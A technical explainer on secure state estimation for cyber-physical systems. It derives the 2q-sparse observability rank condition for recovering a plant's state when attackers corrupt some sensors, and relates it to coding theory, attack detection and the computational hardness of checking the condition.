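# Secure state estimation and sparse observability: the rank conditions for recovery from adversarial sensors and Byzantine learning agents

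## Estimating a state from sensors that may lie

Secure state estimation is the problem of recovering the state of a physical system from its sensor readings when an attacker controls an unknown subset of the sensors. The state is the vector x of n numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as the position and velocity of a vehicle or the voltage angles across a power grid. Control software acts on its estimate of the state, so a false estimate leads to wrong commands. For linear systems without noise, an estimator can withstand q corrupted sensors if and only if the remaining readings still determine the state no matter which 2q sensors are removed.

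### The system and a small example

The usual model consists of two equations:

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

Time t runs in whole steps, and the n-by-n matrix A turns the state at one step into the state at the next. The vector y(t) holds the readings of the p sensors. Each row of the matrix C lists the weights that one sensor uses to combine the n numbers of the state into a reading. The attack vector e(t) holds whatever an attacker has added to the readings. The engineer knows A and C.

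Real plants also receive commands, such as a motor voltage or a valve setting. If the estimator knows these commands, it can subtract their effect, so they make no difference here. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) leave them out for that reason in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*.

For example, the state of a vehicle on a straight track consists of its position and velocity, so n = 2. In each step the position grows by the velocity and the velocity stays constant, which gives A = [[1,1],[0,1]], written row by row. The vehicle has five sensors, so p = 5. Sensors 1, 2 and 3 measure position, so each has the row [1,0] in C. Sensors 4 and 5 measure velocity and have the row [0,1]. If the vehicle starts at 10 metres and moves 2 metres per step, an uncorrupted position sensor reports 10, 12, 14 and so on, and an uncorrupted velocity sensor reports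 2 every time.

### When honest readings determine the state

Without an attack, the first readings are Cx(0), the next are CAx(0), and the ones after that are CA²x(0). Placing C, CA, CA², and so on up to CA^(T-1) vertically in one matrix gives the stacked observability matrix for a window of T steps. Multiplying this matrix by x(0) gives every reading in the window. Recovering the starting state x(0) is enough, because repeatedly multiplying it by A gives the current state.

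The rank and kernel of the stacked matrix determine whether the readings identify the starting state. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Its kernel is the set of vectors that it multiplies to zero. If the kernel of the stacked matrix contains a nonzero vector z, then the starting states x(0) and x(0) + z produce identical readings throughout the window, and no computation can tell them apart. If the kernel contains only the zero vector, which happens exactly when the rank is n, only one starting state fits the readings. Engineers call such a system observable.

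Collecting readings for more than n steps doesn't help, at least when the readings are free of noise. By the Cayley-Hamilton theorem, A^n is a weighted sum of lower powers of A, so every row beyond CA^(n-1) repeats information already in the stack.

On the track, position sensor 1 alone contributes the rows [1,0] and [1,1] in two steps. These rows are independent, so the rank is 2, and two readings from this sensor determine both the starting position and velocity. The first reading is the starting position, and the second minus the first is the velocity. For example, readings of 10 and 12 mean a start at 10 metres and a velocity of 2.

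A velocity sensor contributes the row [0,1] at every step, so the rank stays at 1 however long the window is. The kernel consists of all states with zero velocity and any position, so two vehicles with the same velocity give identical velocity readings forever, even if one starts at 10 metres and the other at 10,000 metres. A second velocity sensor only adds more copies of the same row. All information about position comes from sensors 1, 2 and 3, so the number of sensors on the vehicle is a poor guide to how many it can lose.

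### What the attacker may do

The attack vector e(t) has one entry per sensor. The entry is zero at every step for an honest sensor and can be any real number at any step for a corrupted one. That includes zero, so a corrupted sensor may give true readings for a while. The attacker corrupts at most q of the p sensors. This limit q, called the attack budget, is the largest number of corrupted sensors that the engineer wants the estimator to withstand. The estimator has no list of the corrupted sensors.

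The set of corrupted sensors is assumed to stay the same throughout the window. Fawzi and colleagues justify this by arguing that an attacker needs much longer to seize a sensor than the estimator needs to collect its readings. They add that if the set changed at every step but stayed the same size, the attacker would have to keep giving up sensors it already controlled. It makes no difference whether readings are falsified in the sensor or on the link that carries them. Encrypting the links is only a partial remedy, because a reading can already be false when the sensor sends it. *Secure state-estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Tabuada and Shoukry, 2019) gives the example of non-invasive spoofing of the sensors in anti-lock brakes.

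A decoder is any procedure that turns a window of possibly corrupted readings into an estimate of the state. We call q attacks correctable if some decoder returns the true state no matter which q sensors an attacker corrupts or what false readings the attacker injects. This condition covers even an attacker who knows A, C, the true state and the decoder. With q = 0, it reduces to ordinary observability.

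Older methods for handling imperfect readings make assumptions about the errors that an attacker need not satisfy. Stochastic estimation gives the errors a probability distribution, and if they are independent and centred on zero, averaging more readings makes the estimate more accurate. Robust control needs no distribution but assumes that disturbances stay within a known bound. Neither assumption protects the average of the three position sensors on the track. If the attacker adds a million metres to sensor 1's reading, the average moves by a third of a million metres, and a larger offset moves it further.

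Large false readings are easy to notice. A more careful attacker would make sensor 1 report 10, 15, 20, which is what an uncorrupted sensor would report on a vehicle moving at 5 metres per step. Only a comparison with the other sensors can expose that sequence as false. Fault-detection engineers make such comparisons, typically by computing one residual (the gap between the readings and a model's prediction) for each way the system might fail. Fawzi and colleagues object that there are too many ways to fail here. If 10 of 100 sensors are corrupted, there are over 17 trillion possible sets of corrupted sensors.

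Adding sensors does not remove the difficulty either. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) count equations and unknowns in *Sparsity in control problems*. A window of T steps gives pT equations, one per reading, but the unknowns are the n numbers of the state and the pT entries of the attack. Two steps on the track give 10 equations in 12 unknowns. A sixth sensor would add two equations and two unknowns, and a longer window also adds equal numbers of each. The state can be recovered only because most sensors are not under attack, so most entries of the attack are zero, though nobody knows which. Ballotta and colleagues call this sparsity the only practical assumption about the attack.

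### Where the problem came from

Fawzi and colleagues motivate their work with two real attacks. In the first, Vitek Boden drove around Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, with stolen radio equipment and sent commands to the local sewage system on at least 46 occasions between February and April 2000. Boden had been site supervisor for the contractor that installed the system, so Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022) treats the case as an insider attack. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that the attack released 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

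In the Maroochy attack, Boden sent false data to the control centre and false commands to the pumps. Staff at first blamed the faults on installation errors. An investigator then traced a stream of corrupting messages to pumping station 14, but found the station in working order. The messages came from another device that used its address. On the last night, Boden used the identity of station 4 to disable the alarms at four stations. The model here covers only the false data, and attacks on commands need a separate theory.

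Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, comes closer to a pure case of false readings. An early version closed valves so that pressure built up in the centrifuges. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, found that the code first recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and then replayed them in a loop to the control logic and the operators' screens. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, describe the same mechanism as 21 snapshots taken one second apart. Langner also thinks, with some reservation, that the malware de-calibrated the pressure sensors so that the devices meant to release excess pressure would treat any pressure as normal. According to Langner, the later and better-known version, which changed the speed of the rotors, suspended the legitimate control code and had no replay, though popular accounts often attribute the replay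 to it.

Stuxnet also shows a limit of secure state estimation. Its malicious code sat between the controller's program and all its inputs, so an estimator running on that controller would have had no trustworthy readings. No decoder can recover the state when every sensor is compromised (q = p). The method protects a plant only if enough readings reach the estimator by routes the attacker does not control.

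The power grid supplied the clearest early proof that existing checks were inadequate. Grid operators estimate the state from meter readings z = Hx + e, where H plays the part of C and e is ordinary meter error. They compute the best-fitting state x̂ and raise an alarm if the residual, the length of z - Hx̂, exceeds a threshold. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to get past this test. The attacker chooses any error c that the estimate is to contain and adds Hc to the readings. The best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

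(z + Hc) - H(x̂ + c) = z - Hx̂,

the same as before. The estimate is wrong by c, and the test gives the result it would have given without the attack. On the track, c = (5,0) means adding 5 metres to all three position sensors and nothing to the velocity sensors. The five readings then agree perfectly on a vehicle 5 metres further along.

The attacker must know H, which grid companies usually keep secret, and must alter the right meters. Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on standard test grids, the largest with 1,122 meters. An attacker limited to a random selection of meters needed between 30 and 70 per cent of them for a reasonable chance of success, while one who could target the weakest point needed four. H therefore determines how many meters an attacker must control to stay consistent with the physics, and the number can be very small. Much of the theory of secure state estimation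 consists of computing similar numbers for systems whose state changes over time.

Coding theory provided a way to correct false data as well as detect it. In *Decoding by Linear Programming*, Candes and Tao (2004) consider a message f of n real numbers, encoded as a longer vector Af of m numbers, an unknown few of which then suffer errors of any size. (Here A is a coding matrix, unrelated to the motion of a plant.) They first recall that accurate decoding is impossible once errors can reach half of the entries. If m = 2n, for example, a received vector could take half its entries from one message's codeword and half from another's. It would be equally far from both codewords, so a receiver could not tell which message was sent.

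Below that limit, Candes and Tao choose the message whose encoding has the smallest sum of absolute differences from the received vector. A computer can do this efficiently, and under suitable conditions on the coding matrix it recovers the message exactly, however large the errors. In their experiments, recovery was exact with up to about 17 per cent of the entries corrupted when the encoding was twice as long as the message, and up to about 34 per cent when it was four times as long.

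Fawzi and colleagues applied this idea to control by replacing the coding matrix with the stacked observability matrix. Because the physics of the plant determines A, this matrix can't be chosen freely for its good properties, as it can in coding theory. A corrupted sensor can also spoil all T of its readings in the window, so errors are counted by sensor rather than by individual entry. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) applies the resulting condition to learned controllers in mobile radio networks, to determine when a safety mechanism still holds if someone falsifies the measurements.

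Given a plant and an attack budget, an engineer must first check whether the plant meets the exact condition for recovering the state, which can be computationally hard for a large plant. If it doesn't, the engineer must add or protect sensors, change the dynamics, or accept a weaker guarantee. If it does, the engineer still has to compute the state fast enough for it to be useful, since the condition guarantees only that some decoder exists. The basic model also leaves out noise, errors in A and C, attackers who reach the actuators or move between sensors, and networks in which no single computer receives all the readings. In such networks the sensors exchange messages, so the problem resembles that of machines training a model together while a few of them send false data.

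## The rank condition and why it removes twice as many sensors as are attacked

Whether an estimator can withstand q corrupted sensors depends on how many sensors respond when the state changes. Suppose the system starts at x(0) + z instead of x(0), where z is a nonzero vector of n numbers. An uncorrupted sensor responds to z if its readings in the window differ between the two starts. Because the system is linear, the difference in readings equals what the sensor would read if the system started at z, whatever x(0) is. Sensor i, with row c_i in C, therefore responds to z if at least one of c_i z, c_i Az, ..., c_i A^(T-1)z is nonzero.

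### Two forms of one theorem

Fawzi and colleagues proved that q attacks are correctable after T steps if and only if more than 2q sensors respond to every nonzero z. In symbols,

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ ... ∪ supp(CA^(T-1)z)| > 2q for every z ≠ 0.

Here supp lists the positions of a vector's nonzero entries, and the bars count the positions in the combined list.

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system k-sparse observable if it stays observable after the removal of any k sensors. They prove that the readings uniquely determine the state and the attack if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable, meaning that the stacked observability matrix still has rank n after the rows of any 2q sensors are deleted.

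*Observability of linear systems under adversarial attacks* (Chong, Wakaiki and Hespanha, 2015) covers continuous-time systems. For these systems, the derivatives of the readings at one instant (Cx, CAx, CA²x and so on) replace successive readings, so the stacked matrix and its rank test are the same.

The two forms are equivalent. After any 2q sensors are removed, a nonzero z lies in the kernel of the remaining stack exactly when all the sensors that respond to z are among those removed. So if some removal leaves a rank below n, some nonzero z has at most 2q responding sensors. Conversely, if some nonzero z has at most 2q responding sensors, removing those and enough others to make 2q leaves z in the kernel of the remaining stack, so the rank is below n.

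Shoukry and Tabuada point out that the rank form is easier to use. The other form requires testing infinitely many values of z, while the rank form requires checking only the finitely many ways to remove 2q sensors. There are still enough of these that checking them all takes a lot of computation.

### Why the condition is necessary and sufficient

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose it fails, so that some nonzero z has at most 2q responding sensors. Split these sensors into two groups, L and M, with at most q sensors in each. Consider a window in which the sensors in L report what they would report without an attack if the system started at z, and all other sensors report zero.

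These readings have two explanations:

- The system started at z, and an attacker made the sensors in M report zero.
- The system started at 0, and an attacker made the sensors in L report the readings that belong to z.

Both explanations require at most q corrupted sensors. A decoder receives the same numbers in either case and returns one answer, so it is wrong in at least one of them. The attack works from any initial state x, not just 0, because adding the honest readings of x to the whole window creates the same ambiguity between x and x + z.

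For the other direction, suppose that q attacks are not correctable. Then some window of readings must be compatible with two different starting states, each with at most q corrupted sensors. (If every possible window had only one compatible starting state, a decoder could find it by searching, at whatever cost.) Call the two states x and x', and the attacks that go with them e and e'. Since both produce the same readings,

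CA^t x + e(t) = CA^t x' + e'(t), and so CA^t (x - x') = e'(t) - e(t)

at every step t of the window. The right-hand side is zero for every sensor that neither attack touches, and together the attacks touch at most 2q sensors. So z = x - x' is a nonzero vector with at most 2q responding sensors, and the condition fails. If the condition holds, q attacks must therefore be correctable.

At most q sensors are ever corrupted, but a false explanation of the readings can treat up to q honest sensors as corrupted instead. The true and false explanations must agree only on the sensors counted as honest under both. There may be as few as p - 2q of these, which is why the condition removes 2q sensors rather than q. If the remaining sensors determine the state, both explanations must have the same state.

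Recovering the initial state x(0) also identifies the sensors whose readings were altered, because subtracting CA^t x(0) from the readings at time t leaves the attack signal. This does not reveal a compromised sensor whose readings were correct throughout the window, but such a sensor introduced no error.

The proof lets the starting state be any vector. Fawzi and colleagues note that an engineer may know more, for example that every number in the state is nonnegative, though they don't pursue the point. Knowing that wouldn't weaken the condition, because the proof uses only differences between two permitted states, and every vector is a difference between two nonnegative ones. Prior knowledge weakens the condition only if it rules out some differences, as knowing the starting position would on the track.

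### The vehicle with one corrupted sensor

The vehicle from the previous section has three position sensors and two velocity sensors. Suppose the engineer wants to withstand one corrupted sensor (q = 1) using readings from a single time step, and the readings are (0,0,0,1,0). No decoder can tell whether the vehicle is standing still at position 0, with state (0,0) and sensor 4 corrupted, or moving through position 0 at 1 metre per step, with state (0,1) and sensor 5 corrupted. The theorem's condition fails here because it requires more than two sensors to respond to z = (0,1), and only the two velocity sensors do so in a single step. Removing them leaves three copies of the row [1,0], which have rank 1, while recovering the state requires rank 2.

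A second step breaks the tie. If the vehicle is standing still, unattacked position sensors report 0 again, and if it is moving they report 1. An attacker with one sensor can falsify at most one of these three reports, so the majority is correct. All five sensors now respond to z = (0,1), because a difference in velocity becomes a difference in position after one step. The three position sensors respond to z = (1,0), and all five respond to any z in which both numbers are nonzero. The smallest count is three, which is more than 2, so the vehicle's motion has raised the number of correctable attacks from 0 to 1 without any new sensor.

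Recovery is not guaranteed if two sensors may be corrupted. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 report 5 at every step and the other three report 0. Either the vehicle is at rest at 0 and sensors 1 and 2 are corrupted, or it is at rest at 5 and sensor 3 is corrupted. The velocity sensors would read 0 in both cases, so the engineer could not tell them apart by waiting for more measurements.

Even so, many attacks on two sensors would fail. If the attacker takes both velocity sensors, for example, the three position sensors still agree, and any other explanation of the readings would require discarding all three. The theorem's guarantee covers the worst choice of sensors and readings, so one pair that the attacker can exploit is enough to rule out a budget of 2.

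### Detecting, discarding and correcting

Some tasks need less redundancy than correction does. If the engineer knows which q sensors are bad, perhaps because their cables have been cut, the estimator can ignore them and recover the state from the remaining sensors, provided those determine it. They do, whichever q sensors fail, if the system is q-sparse observable.

The same condition is enough to detect an attack on q unknown sensors. An attack is undetectable only if the readings exactly match the readings that unattacked sensors would give from some starting state x' other than the true one, x. The attacker must then add CA^t(x' - x) to the readings at every step t, which means falsifying every sensor that responds to x' - x. An attacker with q sensors can't do this if every nonzero vector has more than q responding sensors. The condition is also necessary, because if some nonzero z had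 q or fewer responding sensors, an attacker could take over those sensors and imitate a shift of the state by z.

Let d be the smallest number of sensors that respond to a nonzero z, taken over all nonzero z. On the track, d = 3 when there are two or more steps.

| Task | Condition | Largest q on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the state without q known bad sensors | d > q | 2 |
| Detect an attack on q unknown sensors | d > q | 2 |
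| Recover the state despite q unknown corrupted sensors | d > 2q | 1 |

If r sensors are known to be bad and up to q unidentified others may be corrupted, recovery requires d > r + 2q, because the sensors left after discarding the r bad ones must still be 2q-sparse observable. If the engineer knows that one position sensor on the track has failed, the other four sensors are not enough to guarantee recovery from even one corrupted sensor, because if the two remaining position sensors disagree, the engineer may be unable to tell which is right.

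The two guarantees in the last rows of the table do not both hold at full strength at the same time. Suppose again that sensors 1 and 2 report 5 and everything else reports 0, and that the vehicle is actually at 0. Detection works because the position sensors disagree. But a decoder built for one corrupted sensor will return 5, because the vehicle could be at 5 if only sensor 3 were corrupted. The decoder therefore returns the wrong state and identifies an uncorrupted sensor as corrupted. An engineer who thinks that two sensors might be corrupted should treat any disagreement as an alarm and not rely on the corrected value.

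Some applications only need to detect an attack. Jang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers*, designed an estimator that works on encrypted readings, so that a remote server can compute the state without seeing it. Encryption also hides any false data from the server. Their method compares the estimate from all the sensors with the estimate from each group of p - q sensors. They set up the encryption to reveal only the differences between these estimates. They assume that the system stays observable after any q sensors are removed and that the rounding is fine enough. A large difference then means that there has been an attack. If all the differences are small, the estimate is close to the true state, even if an attack is present.

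### Sensors as the symbols of a code

The same thresholds appear in the theory of error-correcting codes. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) makes the correspondence explicit. All the readings that one sensor sends in a window of n steps count as a single symbol, and the symbols from all p sensors form a codeword. Each starting state has its own codeword. An attacker who corrupts q sensors can change q symbols in any way.

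On the track, a vehicle that starts at 10 metres with a velocity of 2 has the codeword

(10,12) (10,12) (10,12) (2,2) (2,2),

and one that starts at 15 metres with the same velocity has

(15,17) (15,17) (15,17) (2,2) (2,2).

These differ in three symbols. The Hamming distance between two codewords is the number of symbols in which they differ, and the minimum distance of a code is the smallest Hamming distance between any two different codewords. Two codewords differ in exactly those symbols whose sensors respond to the difference between the two states, so the minimum distance is the number d defined above.

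To turn one codeword into another, an attacker has to change at least d symbols, so the receiver can detect any attack on up to d - 1 sensors. To correct an attack, the receiver chooses the codeword that differs from the received one in the fewest symbols. After q changes, the received symbols differ from the true codeword in at most q places and from any other codeword in at least d - q. The true codeword is the closest if q < d - q, which is the condition d > 2q. When T = 1, the plant's motion has no effect, and Fawzi and colleagues point out that their condition then becomes the standard definition of a code over the real numbers that corrects q errors. The argument does not use linearity, and Mishra and colleagues note that it also applies to nonlinear systems without noise.

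That paper defines sparse observability by the number of sensors kept instead of the number removed. Mishra and colleagues call a system θ-sparse observable if θ is the smallest number such that any θ sensors are enough to determine the state. Their condition for withstanding k attacks is θ ≤ p - 2k, so a lower number is better in their sense, while a higher number is better in the sense used here. The track is 2-sparse observable in the sense used here, since it survives the loss of any two sensors, and 3-sparse observable in theirs, since any three sensors suffice.

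Their worked example has five sensors, θ = 2 and an attacker who controls two sensors. The system stays observable after losing any three sensors and has a minimum distance of 4, so it can correct an attack on one sensor but not on two. A reader who took "2-sparse observable" in Shoukry and Tabuada's sense would think it tolerates the loss of only two.

Chong and Kuijper (2016), in *Vulnerability of linear systems against sensor attacks*, also drew on coding theory to derive sufficient conditions for detection and correction. They summarised a plant's security in a single number, the security index. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, define this index as the smallest number of sensors an attacker must corrupt for the attack to be undetectable, which is again d.

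Lee and colleagues combined these ideas under the name redundant observability. A system is q-redundant observable if it stays observable after any q or fewer sensors are removed, which is the same as being q-sparse observable. They proved that this property is equivalent to being able to detect all attacks on q sensors, and also to having a security index greater than q. Correcting attacks on q sensors is equivalent to detecting attacks on 2q, so it requires 2q-redundant observability. They state in their conclusion that a 2q-redundant observable system has an index of 2q + 1, but they prove only that the index is at least that. For example, a system with five sensors that can each determine the whole state alone is 2-redundant observable, but its index is 5 rather than 3.

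Lee and colleagues tested their estimator in simulation on three rotating discs joined in a row by flexible shafts. The state consists of three angles and three speeds. Three sensors measure the angles of the discs, and two measure the differences in angle between neighbouring discs. The security index is 3. It can't be higher because turning all three discs by the same amount leaves the differences unchanged, so only the three angle sensors respond. Adding more difference sensors would not raise the index.

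### How large the attack budget can be

2q must be less than p, because removing all the sensors leaves nothing to estimate from. Similarly, no code can correct errors in half of its entries. In their 2026 survey, Ballotta and colleagues present both forms of the theorem as the standard result and describe the theory for stored windows of readings as well established. They say that secure estimation is impossible when more than half of the sensors are under attack, but Shoukry and Tabuada's theorem shows that it is already impossible when exactly half are. For example, if two of four sensors are attacked, the decoder can face a tie between the true state and a false one.

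The largest whole number below p/2 is ⌈p/2 - 1⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. It is 2 for five sensors and 17 for 35. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all pairs of matrices (A, C) reach this maximum after n steps. "Almost all" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so drawing the entries of A and C at random from a continuous distribution gives an exception with probability zero.

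This follows from a broader result that also covers attacks on actuators, but a shorter argument works for sensors alone. Sensor i can determine the state by itself if the n rows c_i, c_i A, ..., c_i A^(n-1) are linearly independent, meaning the matrix they form has a nonzero determinant. That determinant is a polynomial in the entries of A and c_i. It is not identically zero, because some systems are observable from one sensor, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. The union of these sets over all p sensors also has measure zero. For every pair (A, C) outside that union, each sensor determines the state alone, so all p sensors respond to every nonzero z and d = p.

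We can use the same kind of argument to measure how much the plant's dynamics help. With a single time step and a random C that has at least n rows, any n rows are independent, so at most n - 1 sensors can read zero for a nonzero z, and d = p - n + 1. For a state of 10 numbers and 35 sensors, d is 26 and the budget is 12 attacked sensors. After 10 steps with a random A, d is 35 and the budget is 17.

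The matrices of engineered plants, however, contain many zeros. A velocity sensor has the row [0,1] because it measures only velocity. The entry of A that would let position affect velocity is zero because the track is level and the vehicle rolls freely. These zeros make the determinant for each velocity sensor zero, so the vehicle has a budget of 1, whereas the formula for random matrices gives 2.

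The gap can be much wider. Fawzi and colleagues simulated a standard test model of a power grid with 14 nodes, five generators and 35 sensors. Of the sensors, 34 measure power and one measures a generator's rotor angle. The power readings depend on differences between angles, so only the angle sensor responds when every angle shifts by the same amount. The formula for random matrices gives a budget of 17, but the true budget is 0, and an attacker who corrupts the angle sensor can't even be detected. Fawzi and colleagues kept that sensor out of the attacker's reach in their simulations because the system is unobservable without it.

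Even if no real plant has entries that are exactly zero, a plant close to an exception may pass the rank test and still give state estimates of little use once its sensors have noise. Suppose the track slopes very slightly, so that velocity grows each step by a thousandth of the position. Both velocity sensors can now determine the position, since it equals 1,000 times the change in velocity over one step. Every sensor then determines the state alone, and the budget given by the rank test rises to 2. But an error of 0.01 in the change of velocity becomes an error of 10 metres in the position.

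Observing for more than n steps doesn't increase the number of attacked sensors that can be tolerated. Rows beyond CA^(n-1) add no new information, so a sensor that has not responded to z in n steps never will. For the vehicle, two steps give as much information as a thousand.

### When only the lasting part of the state matters

Sometimes a controller does not need exact recovery, only an estimate whose error shrinks to zero over time. The rank condition can then leave out any part of the state that decays to zero by itself.

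Suppose the vehicle's state includes a third number, the temperature of its motor above that of the surroundings. This excess halves at every step, and only one sensor, a thermometer, responds to it. The number of corrupted sensors that exact recovery can tolerate therefore drops from 1 to 0. But an estimator could ignore the thermometer and set its estimate of the excess to zero. If the excess starts at 50 degrees, the error is below 0.05 degrees after ten steps. The position and velocity are as easy to recover as before, so the vehicle still withstands one corrupted sensor in the weaker sense that the estimation error shrinks toward zero.

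The general condition relaxes the rank requirement by letting the stack that remains after removing any 2q sensors have a nonzero kernel, provided that A^t z shrinks to zero as t grows for every z in that kernel. Equivalently, each eigenvector of A whose eigenvalue has absolute value at least 1 must produce a nonzero reading in more than 2q sensors. (An eigenvector is a nonzero vector that A only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue.) Control engineers call the version without attacks detectability, a term unrelated to detecting attacks.

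The earlier proof needs only small changes. If A^t z does not tend to zero for some z in such a kernel, the two explanations built from z remain compatible with the readings forever, and no estimate can approach both of the states they imply, A^t z and 0. If A^t z tends to zero for every such z, the decoder can collect n steps of readings, choose any starting state that explains them with at most q corrupted sensors, and multiply it repeatedly by A. At most 2q sensors respond to the difference between the chosen starting state and the true one, so this difference lies in one of these kernels and the error tends to zero.

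The relaxation changes nothing for the original vehicle, because a difference in position or velocity never fades on a frictionless track. It also depends on the model describing the decay correctly. If an unknown source keeps heating the motor, the estimated temperature stays wrong.

Fawzi and colleagues proved a related result about control. If a feedback law can drive the state to zero fast enough, whichever q sensors are corrupted, then q attacks must be correctable. The speed requirement matters because a controller can let the motor cool at its natural rate without measuring the temperature, but needs to know the temperature to cool it faster.

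## Checking whether a given system meets the condition

Whether a plant is 2q-sparse observable depends only on A and C, so an engineer can check this once, before any attack. The direct method is to take each set of 2q sensors, delete its rows from the full stacked observability matrix, and compute the rank of what remains. If the rank is n every time, the state can be recovered even when q sensors are corrupted. Smaller sets need no separate test, because restoring rows never lowers the rank.

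### Deleting sensors set by set

On the track with q = 1, the condition must be tested for each of the 10 pairs of sensors that could be deleted. All the tests pass because every deletion leaves at least one position sensor, which determines the state alone. With q = 2, there are five sets of four sensors to delete. Deleting sensors 1 to 4 leaves only a velocity sensor, whose observability matrix has rank 1, so that test fails.

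The number of sets grows quickly. With 35 sensors and q = 4, there are 23,535,820 sets of eight, which would take about six and a half hours to check at 1,000 rank computations a second. Finding the largest budget means increasing the number of deleted sensors until some deletion lowers the rank below n. The number deleted at that point is d, the smallest number of sensors that respond to a nonzero state, and the budget is the largest whole number below d/2. Fawzi and colleagues say this search takes 2^p rank computations in the worst case. For 35 sensors, that is about 34 billion computations, which would take more than a year at the same speed.

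Showing that a system fails the condition can be much faster than showing that it meets it, because one failing set is enough. On the 14-node power grid, deleting the rotor-angle sensor alone makes the system unobservable. About 23 per cent of the sets of eight contain that sensor, so an engineer who tried sets in random order would usually find a failure within the first few.

### Two problems that are hard in general

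A positive answer is harder to reach. Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* that deciding whether a system is k-sparse observable is coNP-complete. Problems in the class coNP have short, quickly checked evidence for every "no" answer, and the complete ones are the hardest in the class. Here the evidence is a set of k sensors whose removal leaves the rank too low, which one rank computation confirms. Nobody knows of equally short evidence for every "yes". No algorithm can solve every case of a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time (a time bounded by a fixed power of the input size) unless P = NP.

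The proof starts from linear degeneracy, the problem of deciding whether a p × n matrix F of rank n has n rows that form a matrix with no inverse. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a "yes" answer can be checked quickly and that the problem is among the hardest of that kind. Mao and colleagues reduce it to sparse observability by setting A = I, the identity matrix, and C = F. The state then never changes, so later readings repeat the first ones and observability depends only on the rank of C. Deleting p - n sensors leaves n rows, so the system is (p - n)-sparse observable if and only if every set of n rows forms an invertible matrix. A fast test for sparse observability would therefore also solve linear degeneracy quickly.

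Compressed sensing, the study of recovering vectors that have few nonzero entries, has the same result with rows and columns exchanged. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (2012) shows that it is coNP-complete to decide whether every set of m columns in an m-row matrix is independent. Zhang, Xia and Liu prove in *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* that computing d is NP-hard (at least as hard as every NP-complete problem) even if each sensor measures exactly one state variable.

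Finding the state from a window of readings is a separate problem, and the engineer must solve it again for each new window. One approach is to look for the state that explains the readings with the fewest corrupted sensors. Mao and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard by reducing the main problem of compressed sensing to it. That problem is to find the solution of Fe = b with the fewest nonzero entries, given a matrix F with independent rows and a vector b.

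The reduction again sets A = I, so each sensor contributes one useful reading. It then chooses C so that the image of C, the set of all vectors Cx, equals the kernel of F. This makes FC = 0, so multiplying uncorrupted readings by F always gives zero. For the readings Y, the reduction takes any solution of FY = b, which Gaussian elimination finds quickly.

Suppose the readings are Y = Cx + e for some state x and attack e. Multiplying by F removes the state and leaves Fe = b. Conversely, if Fe = b, then F(Y - e) = 0, so Y - e lies in the kernel of F. It therefore equals Cx for some x, and e is a possible attack. The possible attacks are exactly the solutions of Fe = b, and the attack on the fewest sensors is the solution with the fewest nonzero entries. A fast algorithm for the sensor problem would therefore solve compressed sensing too.

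A parked vehicle with three position sensors is a small example. All three sensors measure the same position, so C is a column of three ones, and F can have the rows [1,-1,0] and [0,1,-1], which compare neighbouring sensors. Readings of (15,10,10) give b = (5,0). The attack e = (5,0,0) satisfies Fe = b with one corrupted sensor and implies that the vehicle is at 10. The attack e = (0,-5,-5) also satisfies the equation, but it requires two corrupted sensors and implies that the vehicle is at 15.

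This theorem covers readings that may have several explanations with equally few corrupted sensors. It doesn't establish that recovery is hard for a plant known to be 2q-sparse observable, where only one state can explain the readings with at most q corrupted sensors. Mao and colleagues conjecture that recovery remains intractable for some of those plants.

### Counting the sensors that observe each eigenvalue

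Both hardness proofs by Mao and colleagues use A = I, which means the plant's state never changes. Many plants have more varied dynamics, and a test based on eigenvectors can check the condition quickly for them.

If deleting some sensors destroys observability, the remaining stack has a nonzero kernel. A state in that kernel gives zero readings at every remaining sensor at every time step, so A maps the kernel into itself. Any nonzero space that A maps into itself contains an eigenvector of A, possibly with complex entries, so some eigenvector v gives zero readings at every remaining sensor. Therefore d is the minimum, over all eigenvectors v of A, of the number of sensors with a nonzero reading c_i v. Fawzi and colleagues proved a version of this for matrices whose eigenvalues all have different absolute values, but the argument here doesn't need that restriction.

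Mao and colleagues check the condition by counting the sensors that can observe each eigenvalue on their own. A sensor observes an eigenvalue λ on its own if the matrix with c_i placed beneath A - λI has rank n, meaning that no eigenvector for λ gives a zero reading at that sensor. The test requires at least 2q + 1 such sensors for each eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue passes, deleting any 2q sensors leaves at least one that observes each eigenvalue, so the system stays observable. A plant with 10 states and 35 sensors needs at most 350 rank computations, and the same results can be used to run the test for every value of q.

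The test is exact when every eigenvalue has geometric multiplicity 1, so that all its eigenvectors are multiples of a single vector v. A sensor i then observes the eigenvalue if and only if c_i v is nonzero. If only 2q sensors observe it, the condition fails, because after deleting them c_i v is zero for every remaining sensor.

The track is such a case, because its matrix has the eigenvalue 1 twice but all the eigenvectors are multiples of (1,0), which represents a vehicle at rest away from the origin. The three position sensors respond to this vector and the two velocity sensors do not, so the count is three and q = 1. This agrees with the result of the ten deletions.

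For plants like this one, the condition can be checked in less than combinatorial time. Ballotta and colleagues write in their survey that checking either form of the condition takes combinatorial time, which is true of the direct procedure and, given the hardness results, likely true of the general problem.

### Eigenvalues with several independent eigenvectors

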